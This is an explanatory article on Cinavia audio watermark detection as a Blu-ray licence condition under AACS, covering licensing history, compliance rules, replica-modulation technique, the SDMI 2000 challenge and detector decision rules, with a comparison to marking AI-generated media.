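# Watermark detection as a licence condition: Cinavia in Blu-ray players and the marking of AI-generated media

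## Watermarks, copy protection and the gap that encryption left

Cinavia is a hidden signal in the soundtracks of commercial films. Verance developed it for the film industry, and since 2009 the licence that every maker of Blu-ray players needs has required players to detect it. A player that finds the signal in an unauthorised copy mutes the sound or stops the film. Engineers call the general technique digital watermarking, and have worked on it since the early 1990s as a way to embed information in a picture or recording so that it remains in every copy.

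Companies that offer AI image, sound and video generators have since adopted the technique, hiding watermarks in the output so that others can recognise it as synthetic. *AI Watermarking* (2026), by Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon had all deployed such marks by September 2025. Legislators in the United States and the European Union have begun to require marks of one kind or another. But a hidden mark is of little use if nothing reads it. The film industry addressed that part of the problem by making a detector a licence condition for Blu-ray players, which raises the question of whether a licence could impose the same requirement on the makers of cameras, phones, editing software and AI generators.

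### The parts of a watermark

An embedded watermark is a change to the sound or picture itself, too faint for people to notice but regular enough for a computer to find. Software called the embedder makes the change. The information the change carries, called the payload, may be only that the item is marked, or it may be a string of bits such as a serial number. The detector is the software or circuit that later examines a file, reports whether the mark is there and reads the payload.

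Spread-spectrum watermarking, a common method, shows how these fit together. Digital sound is a long list of numbers, typically 48,000 for each second of a film soundtrack. The embedder holds a secret pattern w of the same length, a random-looking sequence of +1s and −1s, and adds a faint copy of it, at strength a, to the original sound x:

y = x + a·w

The detector holds the same pattern. It multiplies the sound it receives by the pattern, number by number, and averages the N results. The pattern multiplied by itself is always 1, so the mark contributes exactly a to the average. The film's own sound has no relation to the pattern, so its products are positive about as often as negative and nearly cancel. What remains of them strays from zero by about σ/√N, where σ is the typical size of the sound. The mark therefore stands out from chance by

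a·√N / σ

standard deviations. A mark at one hundredth of the strength of the soundtrack, which a listener would struggle to hear, reaches 2.2 standard deviations after one second and 6.9 after ten.

The formula also shows why inaudibility, robustness and capacity compete. Inaudibility (for pictures, invisibility) requires a small a, which makes the mark harder to find. Robustness means that the detector still finds the mark after someone has compressed, cropped, resampled or re-recorded the file. These changes weaken the mark or add noise, so a robust mark must be stronger or longer than an unaltered file would require. Capacity is the number of payload bits that fit into a given stretch of sound, and each bit needs its own part of that stretch. If the embedder divides those ten seconds among ten bits, adding the pattern for a 1 and subtracting it for a 0, each bit gets one second, and roughly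 one message in seven or eight will contain an error. Short texts have very little capacity, and Fábrega and colleagues point out that a date and time cannot be hidden in a single character.

A detector's designer sets a threshold to turn its score into a yes or a no. An unmarked item that scores above the threshold is a false positive, and the false positive rate is the share of unmarked items that the detector wrongly reports as marked. A marked item that scores below the threshold is a false negative. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. In the example above, a threshold halfway between zero and the expected score gives an error rate of about 1 in 3,700 in each direction. But a two-hour film contains 720 stretches of ten seconds, and a player that tested each of them would wrongly stop more than one unmarked film in six. If the player gathered forty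 seconds of sound before each decision, it would wrongly stop fewer than one unmarked film in a billion, but an illicit copy would play a little longer before the player responded. Real marks are more elaborate than this and lose strength in compression, but the arithmetic explains why a designer who cares about false positives will usually accept a slow detector. OpenAI built a watermark for text and decided against releasing it, and Fábrega and colleagues list concern about even a low false positive rate among OpenAI's stated reasons.

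### Metadata, fingerprints and forensic marks

In the bills, laws and official guidance that Fábrega and colleagues read, "AI watermarking" sometimes means only invisible marks, sometimes both visible and invisible marks, and sometimes any method of tracking where content came from. Two of the other tracking methods work quite differently from an embedded watermark.

Provenance metadata is a record, attached to a file, of who or what made it, with which tool, and what edits followed. The best-known format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Google, OpenAI, Sony and the Associated Press. The record can hold far more than a watermark can, and a digital signature lets anyone check that nobody has altered it, without the statistical errors of a watermark detector. But the record is stored alongside the picture rather than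 in its pixels, so it is lost when someone takes a screenshot or a program saves the file without it. The resulting file looks like one that never had a record.

A fingerprint is a short summary that a computer calculates from the content and compares with a database of summaries of known works. It adds nothing to the file, so there is nothing to strip out, and it works even on recordings that predate the system. But it recognises only what is already in the database, and the machine doing the checking has to reach that database. A disc player that never goes online would need to store summaries of every film it might meet, including films that nobody has made yet. A newly generated image matches nothing at all unless the company that generated it has filed a fingerprint. (Some of the copyright literature also calls a watermark a "fingerprint" when its payload differs from one recipient to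 the next. That is still a watermark, since it changes the file.)

Cinemas use watermarks with such individual payloads. The projection equipment writes a time stamp and its own identity into the soundtrack while the film runs, so that investigators who find a pirated recording can trace it to a particular projector. These forensic marks help only after the film has been stolen. *Workflows for Embedding Content Protection Watermarks in Theatrical Soundtracks*, a paper in the journal of the Society of Motion Picture and Television Engineers, contrasts them with content protection marks such as Cinavia. It describes a mark that sound engineers add in post-production and that can stop an unauthorised copy from playing.

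### How AACS locks a disc

Blu-ray's main protection is an encryption system called the Advanced Access Content System (AACS). In July 2004 IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Panasonic, Sony, Toshiba, Disney and Warner Bros. announced a joint body, AACS LA, to develop and license it. Their press release survives in Audioholics' *Movie Industry and Tech Companies Unite to Develop New Consumer Entertainment Experiences* (2004). AACS LA's *AACS Adopter Agreement* (2022), the licence for makers of players, lists the same eight groups as founders. From the start, the membership combined companies that sell films with companies that sell the machines and software to play them, and Sony did both.

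AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System (AACS) Introduction and Common Cryptographic Elements Book* (2012) describes how the encryption works. The film is encrypted on the disc, and the title key that decrypts it is also on the disc in encrypted form. Decrypting the title key requires a media key, which does not appear on the disc in readable form. A player with valid device keys can calculate the media key by using them to process the Media Key Block, a block of data on the disc. AACS LA generates the block and supplies the device keys, which are secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into the player. The player then uses the media key to decrypt the title key, and the title key to decrypt the film. Pressed discs also carry an identifier that recordable discs cannot reproduce, so copying the encrypted data onto a blank disc does not produce a working copy.

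The Media Key Block also lets AACS LA revoke a player's device keys. If someone extracts and publishes those keys, AACS LA can issue a new block that they cannot open. Suppose four players, A, B, C and D, sit at the tips of a branching tree, with a key at every tip and fork. Each player can work out all the keys in the tree except those on the line from its own tip down to the root. To shut out A, AACS LA encrypts the media key under the key at A's tip, which B, C and D can derive but A cannot. To shut out both A and B, it uses the key at the fork where their branches meet. Shutting out players that are not neighbours requires smaller trees with their own keys, and each revocation takes an average of 1.28 encrypted entries. The real tree uses 31-bit device numbers, which allow about two billion positions.

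A revocation takes effect only through new discs. A disc bought last year still has the old block, so the leaked keys still decrypt it.

### What the lock cannot reach

One aim of AACS is to let only licensed devices that follow the rules access protected films. It cannot control a copy that has been decrypted or was never encrypted.

Encrypting a disc cannot stop someone from recording the picture and sound with a camcorder in a cinema, weeks or months before the disc exists. People can also copy the film from the disc itself. A player has to decrypt a film to show it, so the unprotected film exists briefly inside every working player, and on a personal computer the owner can inspect the memory where this happens. On 26 December 2006 a programmer using the name muslix64 published a tool that decrypted AACS films, given the right keys, and others soon found keys in the memory of running player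 software. AACS LA announced in April 2007 that it had expired the compromised keys. Further keys leaked, and revoking keys cannot re-encrypt a film that someone has already decrypted.

Both routes produce an ordinary unencrypted copy. Home videos are also unencrypted, and people expect their players to show them, so a player cannot use encryption to tell a ripped feature film from a home video.

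A player can use a watermark to make the distinction, because the watermark is part of the sound and remains when the encryption is gone. Samsung (2020) gives customers the example of a film recorded in a cinema with a camcorder. The recording picks up the soundtrack together with its Cinavia mark, and a player with Cinavia will not play a disc burned from it. Home releases can carry a different mark. If a player finds that mark on a disc without the encryption that should accompany it, the mismatch shows that the disc is a copy.

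A player that doesn't implement AACS gets only scrambled data from an encrypted disc, while one that ignores a watermark still plays the film perfectly. Encryption therefore gives manufacturers a reason to cooperate, but a watermark does not. They may even have a reason to leave the detector out, since customers do not pay extra for a player that stops. AACS LA first licensed Blu-ray players on interim terms. According to CDRinfo's *Audio Watermark Licensing Started For Blu-Ray and HD DVD*, those players did not detect the watermark, whereas players licensed under the final terms would detect it and respond. The same marked copy would therefore play on an older machine but stop on a newer one.

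### Embedding, preserving, detecting, responding

A mark has an effect only if someone embeds it, it survives, something checks for it, and detecting it triggers a response. A law or contract can require any one of these without requiring the others.

Whoever makes or releases the content, such as a film studio or a company whose AI system generates images, has the duty to embed the mark. The duty to preserve it falls on everyone who handles the file afterwards, including providers of editing programs, converters and websites that compress user uploads. A mild version of this second duty forbids only deliberate removal, while a demanding one requires the mark to remain readable after processing. The two versions differ widely because, as Fábrega and colleagues note, routine image compression can remove a mark without anyone intending it.

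The duty to detect falls on the machine or service that receives the content. Publishing a detector for anyone to use is a much smaller burden on a company than running one on every file. The duty to respond covers what the machine or service must do once it detects a watermark. Cinavia's response is to stop playback or temporarily mute the sound. This applies in cars too, and BMW lists the on-screen messages for its customers. With generated media, the response could be as light as a caption.

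Cinavia's rules required players to detect and respond to the watermark but let studios decide whether to embed it. AACS LA's 2022 player licence requires players made after a set date to screen the soundtrack. The studios' contract, AACS LA's *AACS Content Participant Agreement* (2009), specifies how studios must embed the marks if they choose to use them, and Verance grants the right to embed under a separate licence. CDRinfo's *High-Def DVD Hardware Modifications Are Necessary to Implement Upcoming Content Protection Technologies* likewise describes the audio watermark as optional for content providers. Pirates could not be expected to preserve the watermark, so its preservation depended mainly on the signal itself, which Verance designed to survive unauthorised copying.

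This division followed the parties' interests. A studio that expects to gain from the mark will add it without being forced to, while the player maker bears the cost of the detector and the complaints of customers whose discs stop playing. Unlike studios, AI companies may put users off by marking their output. Laws on generated media mostly start with embedding or labelling. Of the 43 American and European bills and laws that Fábrega and colleagues examined, 14 require AI providers to mark what their systems produce and 26 require users to disclose that they used AI.

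## How the Blu-ray licence made detection compulsory

Without device keys, a player can show hardly any of the films people buy it to watch, and makers can get the keys only under licence from AACS LA. The keys are therefore the hook, meaning something a maker needs so much that it accepts conditions it would rather avoid.

The licence for makers of players, drives and software is the Adopter Agreement, and a company that signs it becomes an Adopter. Under section 3.0, an Adopter that builds AACS technology or AACS keys into a product must make the product follow the Compliance Rules, an exhibit more than eighty pages long. Part 4 requires players to screen soundtracks for Cinavia. AACS LA lets Adopters choose which categories of product to make, but they must follow all the rules for those products.

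AACS LA cannot technically stop a machine from playing an unencrypted copy, but it can withhold the keys to encrypted discs unless the maker also accepts conditions on unencrypted ones. A maker that wants to sell a machine that plays both has to accept those conditions.

Makers could not easily avoid this by building a Blu-ray player without AACS. They also need a licence for the disc format, and the Blu-ray Disc Association lists AACS as one of the format's three content protection systems. CDRinfo described a six-month grace period for new film players without AACS, starting when interim AACS licences became available. In turn, before ordering AACS keys, an Adopter must have signed any format licence its product needs and be in good standing under it.

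The clauses described here come from a later revision of the 2009 agreement. The main text dates from May 2022 and its Compliance Rules from November 2012. AACS LA had changed some of the watermark rules by then, since the November text refers to a January 2012 version with different rules for recordable discs. Ultra HD Blu-ray, the successor format, uses a newer system, AACS2, which AACS LA licenses separately.

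### From interim licence to requirement, 2006 to 2012

The founders of AACS LA announced the interim licences on 22 February 2006 (Widescreen Review, *Next Generation Content Protection Specification*, 2006). These licences did not yet require detection. In the same month, AACS LA approved Verance's watermark for use on pre-recorded discs, according to a Verance announcement carried by Widescreen Review (2007). Studios were therefore allowed to use the mark on discs years before players were required to detect it.

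The interim terms already had a name, "Consumer Mark", for the Cinavia state that belongs on home releases, which AACS LA later renamed the Trusted Source Mark.

In July 2007 Verance began offering its detector to makers of Blu-ray and HD DVD players, and said it expected AACS LA's final licences to require one. HD DVD, Blu-ray's rival at the time, also used AACS, so a maker could not avoid the expected requirement by choosing one format over the other. Makers had little reason to buy a detector early, however, because no title on either format had used the watermark yet, according to CDRinfo's report on the offer.

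AACS LA published the final agreement on 5 June 2009. It had taken a year to arrive and had seemed imminent for several months, according to Copyright and Technology's *AACS Publishes Final Adopter Agreement* (2009). The same day, Verance announced in a press release that the agreement made commercial deployment of Cinavia in Blu-ray players possible. Copyright and Technology called the agreement a "lifeline" for Verance, because until then its detectors had mostly gone into players for DVD-Audio, a music format that sold poorly.

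The final agreement also introduced Managed Copy, which allowed the buyer of a disc to make an authorised copy after the player got permission from a server. Player makers hoped that this would persuade more people to move from DVD to Blu-ray. The agreement links Managed Copy to the detector in at least one place, although Copyright and Technology does not describe the two as a trade between makers and studios. For eighteen months, studios could keep pressing discs from masters made under the interim terms even if those discs did not support Managed Copy, but discs carrying the Trusted Source Mark had to support it from the start.

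Studios that wanted to keep releasing films on Blu-ray had to accept the new licences by 4 December 2009, according to Digital Trends' *AACS Finalizes Managed Copy for Blu-ray Discs*. By then the first detectors were already in people's homes. Sony had added Cinavia detection to the PlayStation 3, a games console that also played Blu-ray films, in November 2009 with version 3.10 of its system software, more than two years before it had to. Because this was an update, consoles that had previously played marked copies could stop playing them.

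The requirement took effect on 1 February 2012. AACS LA left the date out of the agreement and gave it to licensees in a separate notice, but other documents confirm it. Law Insider's *Secure Video Paths Sample Clauses*, a collection of contract wording, includes a clause requiring AACS-licensed disc players to detect watermarks after that date. Philips (2017) tells customers that all its Blu-ray players shipped from February 2012 include Cinavia. Makers therefore had almost 32 months between the publication of the final agreement and the start of the requirement.

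The clause in Law Insider's collection also goes further than AACS LA's requirement. It comes from a contract with a service that delivers protected films in high definition. Within two years of February 2012, the service had to require detection in certain new devices that could both play Blu-ray discs and receive its films. This was a condition of supplying the films, so it did not depend on AACS keys. One sample clause is evidence that a film owner asked for this, but it does not show that many services agreed.

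### Which machines and which discs

Part 4 applies to licensed players and to licensed copiers, the machines or programs that make authorised copies. Player software on a personal computer counts as a player. The computer's disc drive, which needs its own AACS licence, does not have to screen.

The duty arises when one of these products reads video from an optical disc in order to play or copy it. AACS LA's definition of the relevant drives covers the drive that reads AACS discs and any second disc reader in the same housing that shares the decoding hardware or software and can play discs with an AACS signature. If the definition had not covered the second reader, a maker could have put an unscreened DVD drive next to the Blu-ray drive.

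Part 4 does not cover files that reach the player from a USB stick or a home network. The one exception is a copy of a disc on the player's own storage. The player may make the copy without screening the disc, but it must screen the copy when someone plays it.

In these rules, "video" covers anything that counts as a motion picture under American copyright law and is mainly meant to run in a fixed, continuous order. A player therefore screens a wedding video on a home-made disc in the same way as a pirated film. Games, books and business documents do not trigger screening, but the player must still screen a film that runs at the same time as a game.

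The screening rules differ for the two marks. The No Home Use Mark belongs on cinema prints and on copies for airlines, cruise ships and similar venues, so it should never appear in home playback. Players must look for it on every disc, encrypted or not. The Trusted Source Mark is supposed to be on some of the discs that people buy, and AACS LA forbids players to screen for it while the film is inside an approved protection system. This keeps players from muting original discs that studios marked correctly.

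The list of approved systems has thirteen entries, including AACS itself, Apple's FairPlay, Microsoft's Windows Media DRM and Widevine. A company can apply to AACS LA to add its own system, which joins the list automatically if AACS LA doesn't object within thirty days. AACS LA's main concern is that a system might become a "laundry channel", in which someone wraps an unauthorised copy in approved protection so that players don't screen it for the mark. A system can meet this concern by rejecting all consumers' recordings, accepting only those from trusted sources, or labelling recordings of unknown origin so that players still screen them.

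### When the duty began for each product

Under Part 4, the general duty to detect begins on the Primary Sunrise Date, which is consistent with the February 2012 requirement. On the Secondary Sunrise Date, AACS LA withdraws several exemptions, mostly for discs that people record themselves.

| What the player reads | Made from the primary date | Made from the secondary date |
|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted disc | Must screen for both marks | Same |
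| Disc recorded with AACS encryption and flagged as not needing Trusted Source screening | May skip the Trusted Source Mark | Must screen for both marks |
| Disc from a DVD recorder that uses the older CPRM encryption | May skip the Trusted Source Mark | Must screen for both marks |
| Soundtrack in a format that the player cannot decode | May pass the sound on unscreened | Must look for another soundtrack on the disc and screen that, but may pass the sound on if there is none |

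For hardware, the relevant date is the day the unit left production. A player finished in January 2012 could lawfully go on sale later without a detector. For software, the relevant date is the day the maker finalised the version. Because a maker can keep copying an old version indefinitely, AACS LA required makers to stop shipping non-compliant software six months after each sunrise date. For products with AACS functions that stay locked until the customer activates them online, the relevant date is the day of activation.

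AACS LA also bars makers from changing how they normally release products or manage stock in order to avoid a sunrise date. Nor may they split recording and playback into separate products for that purpose.

The change from interim to final licence could also have delayed detection. After signing the final agreement, a company could keep making its existing models under the old rules for eighteen months. AACS LA excluded the watermark duties from this grace period, so existing models had to comply from the sunrise date even if that meant redesigning them. Without the exclusion, a maker that signed late in 2011 could have produced players without detectors until 2013.

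Players already sold were exempt. Their makers could send them software updates without adding a detector, unless the update in effect turned the old player into a new product with new AACS functions. Philips nevertheless offered updates that added Cinavia to players shipped before February 2012, as Sony had done for the PlayStation 3, but owners who never installed such an update kept a player without a detector.

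### How AACS LA can change the rules

Section 4.2 lets AACS LA amend the Compliance Rules that bind Adopters if it gives thirty days' notice. After that, Adopters have ninety days to adopt a change that requires no material redesign, and eighteen months for one that does. When the ninety-day limit applies, they have up to eighteen months to sell products completed before the notice period ended.

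AACS LA agreed not to revise the rules in a way that materially raises the cost or complexity of players, unless it and the owners of the AACS patents conclude that protecting content requires the change. That exception covers most changes to a watermark rule, because the watermark exists to protect content.

Adopters can also propose changes. AACS LA may not unreasonably reject a proposal if a majority of adopters, numbering at least ten, support it and it meets six conditions. One condition is that the change must preserve or improve the basic level of security. A proposal to drop the detector would have had difficulty meeting that condition, so makers were unlikely to be able to remove the duty by voting. Section 4.2 mentions a right to terminate the agreement over a change to the technical specifications, but not over a change to the Compliance Rules.

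### No help with bypassing

Part 4 prohibits makers from installing the detector and then making it easy to avoid, for example with a menu option that turns it off. An Adopter may not distribute a player whose standard configuration automates or directly facilitates avoiding screening. After the sale, it may not give customers specific instructions for configuring the player that way, or advertise that this is possible.

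Many companies sell their player software or circuits to other firms, which build them into finished products. AACS LA asks only that these Adopters use "reasonable efforts" to impose the same ban on their customers, and that they cooperate with AACS LA if those efforts fail. The ban also binds only those who have signed a contract, so it does not cover an independent programmer who publishes a way round the detector, though copyright law may still apply.

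### What the studios accepted in return

If studios could have marked whatever they liked, they could have caused trouble for player makers without suffering any themselves. Suppose a studio marked the version of a film it sold to television, and viewers were allowed to record the broadcast. If a viewer put the recording on a blank disc without approved protection, the player would mute a lawful copy. The viewer would probably complain to the player's maker. AACS LA warns of such "adverse consumer experiences" in a note attached to the rules.

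Part 4 therefore limits where studios may put each mark. The limits apply to companies that supply films under either of AACS LA's two parallel contracts, the Content Participant Agreement and the *AACS Content Provider Agreement* (2012). Whoever embeds the Trusted Source Mark must believe in good faith that they have the rights to the film. If the film is distributed to consumers, it must be through an approved distribution technology. Its copying code must normally be set to "Copy Never", so that any copy needs separate permission, such as an online authorisation. In ordinary authorised use, the film must not end up on a disc without approved protection. The studio could not use the mark in the television example, where viewers may record freely.

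The studio must also make the marked film available in a form that suits the AACS system, and AACS LA allows three ways to do this. The studio can release the film in substantially similar form under AACS protection within six months of its first distribution. It can let consumers make an authorised copy that AACS protects. Or it can release the film under the older DVD encryption, with an added AACS signature that players use to confirm the disc is genuine. This requirement gave makers some assurance that their detectors would not be protecting films that customers had no proper way to buy or copy.

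A studio may embed the No Home Use Mark only in versions of a title that should not reach homes, such as cinema prints. If it does so, it must later release the title in AACS-protected form as its own licence requires. If the studio puts a version with this mark on a disc, perhaps for an airline, the label must make clear that it is not for home use, and the disc must be formatted so that an ordinary player would not play it.

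AACS LA can limit how strongly studios embed the Trusted Source Mark. Companies that prepare discs for pressing may add either mark only when a film company that has signed a licence instructs them to. Embedding is optional, so a studio that found these limits too burdensome could leave its films unmarked.

### Verance's separate licence

Signing with AACS LA does not give an Adopter the right to build a Cinavia detector. The companies behind AACS license the patents needed to use the encryption, but they exclude patents on watermarking and data embedding. The technical documents for the detector also come from Verance. To meet the agreement's detection requirement, a maker therefore needs a separate licence from Verance, which is not a party to the agreement.

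Verance charged both the makers of Blu-ray players and the studios. The technology site AnandTech reported in March 2012 that player makers paid between $10,000 and $300,000 each, plus the cost of the detection software. Studios paid $50 for every soundtrack they marked and four cents for every disc that carried a marked soundtrack. A release of a million discs would have cost a studio a little over $40,000.

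For comparison, AACS LA's own fee schedule, dated June 2009, started with an annual charge of $25,000, rising to at most $40,000 for a company that made several kinds of product. A maker of one million players a year could buy a separate set of keys for each player at ten cents a set, for a total of $135,000 including order fees and the basic annual charge. If the players shared keys, which the maker had to replace regularly, the total would be about $37,000 a year. The watermark licence could cost more than the keys. But a watermark fee of $300,000 spread over a million players is only thirty cents each, and large makers may well have worried more about customer complaints than about the price. For a small maker with 10,000 players, even the lowest watermark fee comes to a dollar each.

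This arrangement put Verance in a strong position, since every maker needed its product and none could choose a competitor's. AACS LA kept one safeguard, the right to suspend or abolish the screening requirement if Verance does not offer Cinavia on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, a common standard in technology licensing that requires an owner to treat all applicants fairly. The threat is serious, because few makers would have any reason to pay Verance without the requirement, but only AACS LA can carry it out. A maker that thinks Verance's price is unreasonable can complain to AACS LA, but this clause does not allow it to stop screening while it waits for an answer.

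Section 3.5 of AACS LA's agreement allows a maker to suspend screening when someone claims that the detector infringes a patent or other intellectual property, because the AACS patent licences leave out watermarking and so offer no protection against such a claim. The maker can do this without waiting for a court ruling if the owner of the rights alleges in a written notice that screening may infringe them in a particular country. A maker may also act on a lawsuit against another Adopter, provided it has good reason to think that the same claim would apply to its own products and that it has no commercially reasonable alternative.

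The suspension covers only products likely to be sold in the country concerned. The maker must still perform any part of the duty that the claim does not affect, unless doing so without the rest would be commercially unreasonable.

The maker has to resume screening once the problem is solved. This can happen if a reasonable alternative design becomes available, if AACS LA rewrites the rules to avoid the claim, if the maker or AACS LA obtains a licence from the claimant on reasonable terms, or if AACS LA or Verance offers to cover the maker's losses. But none of them has to buy a licence or offer to cover losses. In principle, then, an unsettled patent dispute could have kept detectors out of new players in a large market for years, while those players still received their keys.

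## How Cinavia marks a soundtrack and how a player decides to act

AACS LA's rules defer to Verance's specifications on how a Cinavia detector reads the mark. Verance's public patents, however, describe the methods from which its audio marks developed.

Petrovic calls the central technique replica modulation in *Apparatus and method for embedding and extracting information in analog signals*, a patent filed in 1998 and first owned by ARIS Technologies. ARIS later merged with Solana, another watermarking company, to form Verance, as reported in Stereophile's *SDMI Phase One Products Will Use Verance Watermarks*. The patent predates the Blu-ray requirement by more than ten years and does not mention Cinavia, so it explains the principle rather than the finished product.

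### A faint copy of the film's own sound

A spread-spectrum pattern is unrelated to the film, so the embedder has to analyse the soundtrack and hide the pattern beneath louder sounds of similar pitch, which keep people from hearing it. Petrovic avoids this analysis by using the soundtrack itself as the pattern. The embedder makes a slightly altered copy of the sound, turns it down and adds it back. The original drowns out the copy because the two have nearly the same frequencies at the same moments.

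As a formula, the marked sound y at time t is

y(t) = s(t) + g·m(t)·r(t)

Here s is the original sound, r is the altered copy, and g is a number below 1 that sets how loud the copy is. The message m is +1 while the embedder writes a 1 and −1 while it writes a 0, so the embedder adds the copy for a 1 and subtracts it for a 0.

In one of Petrovic's examples, the embedder takes the part of the sound above 500 hertz, shifts every frequency in it by 50 hertz, and writes 25 bits per second, each lasting 40 milliseconds. If the shift is upward, a steady tone at 1,000 hertz is joined by a faint tone at 1,050 hertz.

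The detector does not need the original soundtrack. It applies the same alteration to the marked sound, and because the mark is so faint, the result is almost identical to r. It then multiplies this copy by the marked sound, which gives approximately

y·r ≈ s·r + g·m·r²

and averages the product over the length of one bit. Engineers call this operation correlation. Since r² is never negative, the term g·m·r² keeps the sign of the message bit, while s·r swings between positive and negative and largely cancels. For the 1,000-hertz tone, s·r consists of one wave at 50 hertz and another at 2,050 hertz. In 40 milliseconds they complete exactly 2 and 82 cycles, so both average to zero. If the tone has an amplitude of 1, what remains is g/2 for a 1 and −g/2 for a 0, and the detector only has to check the sign.

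Film soundtracks do not cancel so neatly. Petrovic points out that choral singing can resemble a frequency-shifted copy, an echo a phase-shifted copy, and tremolo a copy with altered loudness. Any of these could confuse a detector that looks for a single kind of alteration. The patent therefore suggests combining several, such as a delay and a frequency shift, because a natural sound is unlikely to match the whole combination.

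Because the copy comes from the soundtrack, its volume rises and falls with the film's, and it disappears in silence. The embedder can also vary g. Petrovic recommends a lower g for strongly tonal music and a higher one for noisy passages, which hide the copy better. The embedder can also run a detector as it works and raise g wherever the mark is hard to read. Some stretches of a film will still carry a much weaker mark than others, and a player has to allow for that.

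A later Verance patent, *Embedding and extraction of information from an embedded content using replica modulation*, describes a variant in which the embedder measures a property of a stretch of sound, such as its short-term autocorrelation (how closely the sound resembles a slightly delayed copy of itself). The embedder then changes the sound just enough to move that measurement to a preset value that represents the desired bit. The detector measures the same property and recovers the bit from its value. AACS LA's rules do not specify which variant Cinavia uses.

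### The secret settings

Anyone can read the patents, so the security of the mark depends on keeping its settings secret. These settings, which Petrovic calls the "stego key", specify which frequencies and moments of the soundtrack carry the mark, what kind of alteration the embedder makes and how large it is. The settings can change during the film according to a secret schedule. For instance, the frequency shift can jump from one value to another.

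The detector needs the same settings as the embedder, and a disc player has to work without an internet connection, so its maker must build those settings into the player. Petrovic warns that someone who learned them could overwrite or obliterate the mark. Combining several alterations gives an attacker more possibilities to search, but does not help once the settings have leaked. Changing the watermark settings would be more awkward than revoking device keys, because players already in homes could not read the new marks without an update.

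### Three bits in fifteen seconds

Cinavia's predecessor was VCMS/A, Verance's mark for DVD-Audio discs, which became mandatory in new DVD-Audio players in June 2001. Its detector had to report three bits for every 15 seconds of music, a rate at which a single eight-bit text character would take 40 seconds. Two of the three bits indicated whether the listener was allowed to copy the recording. The third was a trigger bit for the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of music companies developing copy protection for digital music.

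The three bits may have been only part of the message. ITWissen's *Verance*, an undated glossary entry that gives no source, describes a 72-bit mark with four bits for copy control, eight for usage and sixty to identify the recording. Even if the entry is right, a player would not have needed the identifier to decide whether to play a disc.

A Blu-ray player needs little more information than a DVD-Audio player did. AACS LA's definitions call for a flag showing that the AACS rules apply to the film, and a field that contains either the No Home Use Mark or one of the Trusted Source states. There are four Trusted Source states, one for each combination of work length (long or short) and decision rule (one of two). The No Home Use Mark brings the field to five possible values, which fit in three bits, and the flag takes a fourth bit. The published rules do not give the actual size of Cinavia's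 payload, but about four bits would be enough for everything AACS LA requires of a detector.

Such a small payload makes the mark much easier to read. Three bits in 15 seconds leave five seconds for each bit, 125 times as long as the 40 milliseconds in Petrovic's example. As with spread-spectrum marks, the strength of the signal relative to chance grows roughly with the square root of the amount of sound the detector averages. The square root of 125 is about 11, so the slower mark could be 11 times fainter, or the interference 11 times stronger, and the detector would read it about as reliably. This is a rough estimate, because the true gain depends on how the designer divides the time between the message, error correction and synchronisation.

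Another reason for writing slowly, according to Petrovic, is that switching the copy rapidly between plus and minus spreads its frequencies. Listeners may begin to hear the copy once its frequencies no longer match those of the original.

The mark needs this spare strength because pirated films may be compressed or recorded with a camcorder in a cinema. Compression formats such as MP3 save space by discarding sounds that listeners would not miss, and a hidden mark is designed to be such a sound. Petrovic criticises earlier marks made of faint tones for this weakness. Compression also damages a mark made from an altered copy of the soundtrack, but a detector can still find what is left by averaging over several seconds. A camcorder recording adds audience noise and the echoes of the room. *Audio watermarking over the air with modulated self correlation* describes a system that copes with echoes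 by repeating the mark in successive short blocks, so that the detector can compare blocks that have passed through the same room.

A payload error that put the No Home Use Mark on a home release would stop it from playing in any compliant machine. *Workflows for Embedding Content Protection Watermarks in Theatrical Soundtracks* therefore covers tools for checking the payload as well as embedding it.

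### The SDMI challenge of 2000

A mark that survives compression and re-recording through a microphone may still be removed by someone who tries. The best public evidence on this for the generation of audio marks before Cinavia comes from a contest run by SDMI, which had already adopted Verance's DVD-Audio mark for the first phase of its plans. From 15 September to 8 October 2000, SDMI invited the public to defeat six further technologies, four of which were audio watermarks.

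For each watermark, SDMI supplied a song without the mark, the same song with the mark, and a different marked song. Contestants had to alter the third recording so that SDMI's detector no longer found a mark but the music still sounded the same. They received neither the detector nor any description of how the marks worked. They could only submit recordings to a website, which told them whether an attempt had succeeded.

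Craver, McGregor and colleagues, a team mainly from Princeton and Rice universities, defeated all four watermarks, and SDMI's website confirmed each success. SDMI offered a small cash payment to successful contestants who agreed to keep their findings confidential. The team declined it and published the results in *Reading Between the Lines* (2001).

One of the four technologies probably came from Verance. After analysing the recordings, the team searched patents and found one granted to ARIS that appeared to describe the same scheme. Petrovic's 1998 patent is a continuation of the application behind it, so the scheme belonged to the same family as replica modulation. A hidden echo is in effect a delayed copy of the sound added back to itself.

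For one of the four marks, both of the team's altered versions of the music passed a listening test that SDMI held after the contest. For the other three, Craver and colleagues acknowledged a debate about sound quality but were confident that, with more marked music to study, they could damage the sound no more than the watermarks did.

The contest was in some ways harder than real piracy. It lasted three weeks, and the team noted that pirates would have more information than SDMI provided, including devices with working detectors. It was easier in another respect, because SDMI gave contestants the same song with and without the mark. Pirates would have to find such a pair themselves, for instance if a studio released both a marked and an unmarked version of a film. Craver and colleagues did not test Cinavia, which Verance introduced years later and could design with their results in mind.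 But after their paper, no studio could safely assume that an audio mark would resist skilled attackers merely because its design was secret.

### Counting intervals

A player acts on a Trusted Source Mark only after its detector has found the mark more than once. The detector divides the film into intervals of equal length and counts how many contain the mark. When the count reaches a threshold, the detector notifies the player, which must begin its response within one second.

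The detector may check the audio continuously or only in selected portions, which takes less computing. If it checks only portions, the first portion must begin within 30 seconds of the start of playback or copying. Verance's specifications determine how much the detector can skip.

AACS LA sets out a primary and a secondary decision rule, each with one version for long works and another for short ones. A long work lasts at least 60 minutes. Episodes of a television series on one disc count as separate short works, even if the disc runs for three hours.

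| Marked work | Rule | Intervals that must contain the mark | Total length of those intervals and any misses | Earliest possible trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes or more | Primary | 7 of 9, each 200 seconds | 30 minutes | 1,400 seconds (23 min 20 s) |
| 60 minutes or more | Secondary | 13 of 15, each 100 seconds | 25 minutes | 1,300 seconds (21 min 40 s) |
| Under 60 minutes | Primary | 7 of 9, each 100 seconds | 15 minutes | 700 seconds (11 min 40 s) |
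| Under 60 minutes | Secondary | 13 of 18, each 50 seconds | 15 minutes | 650 seconds (10 min 50 s) |

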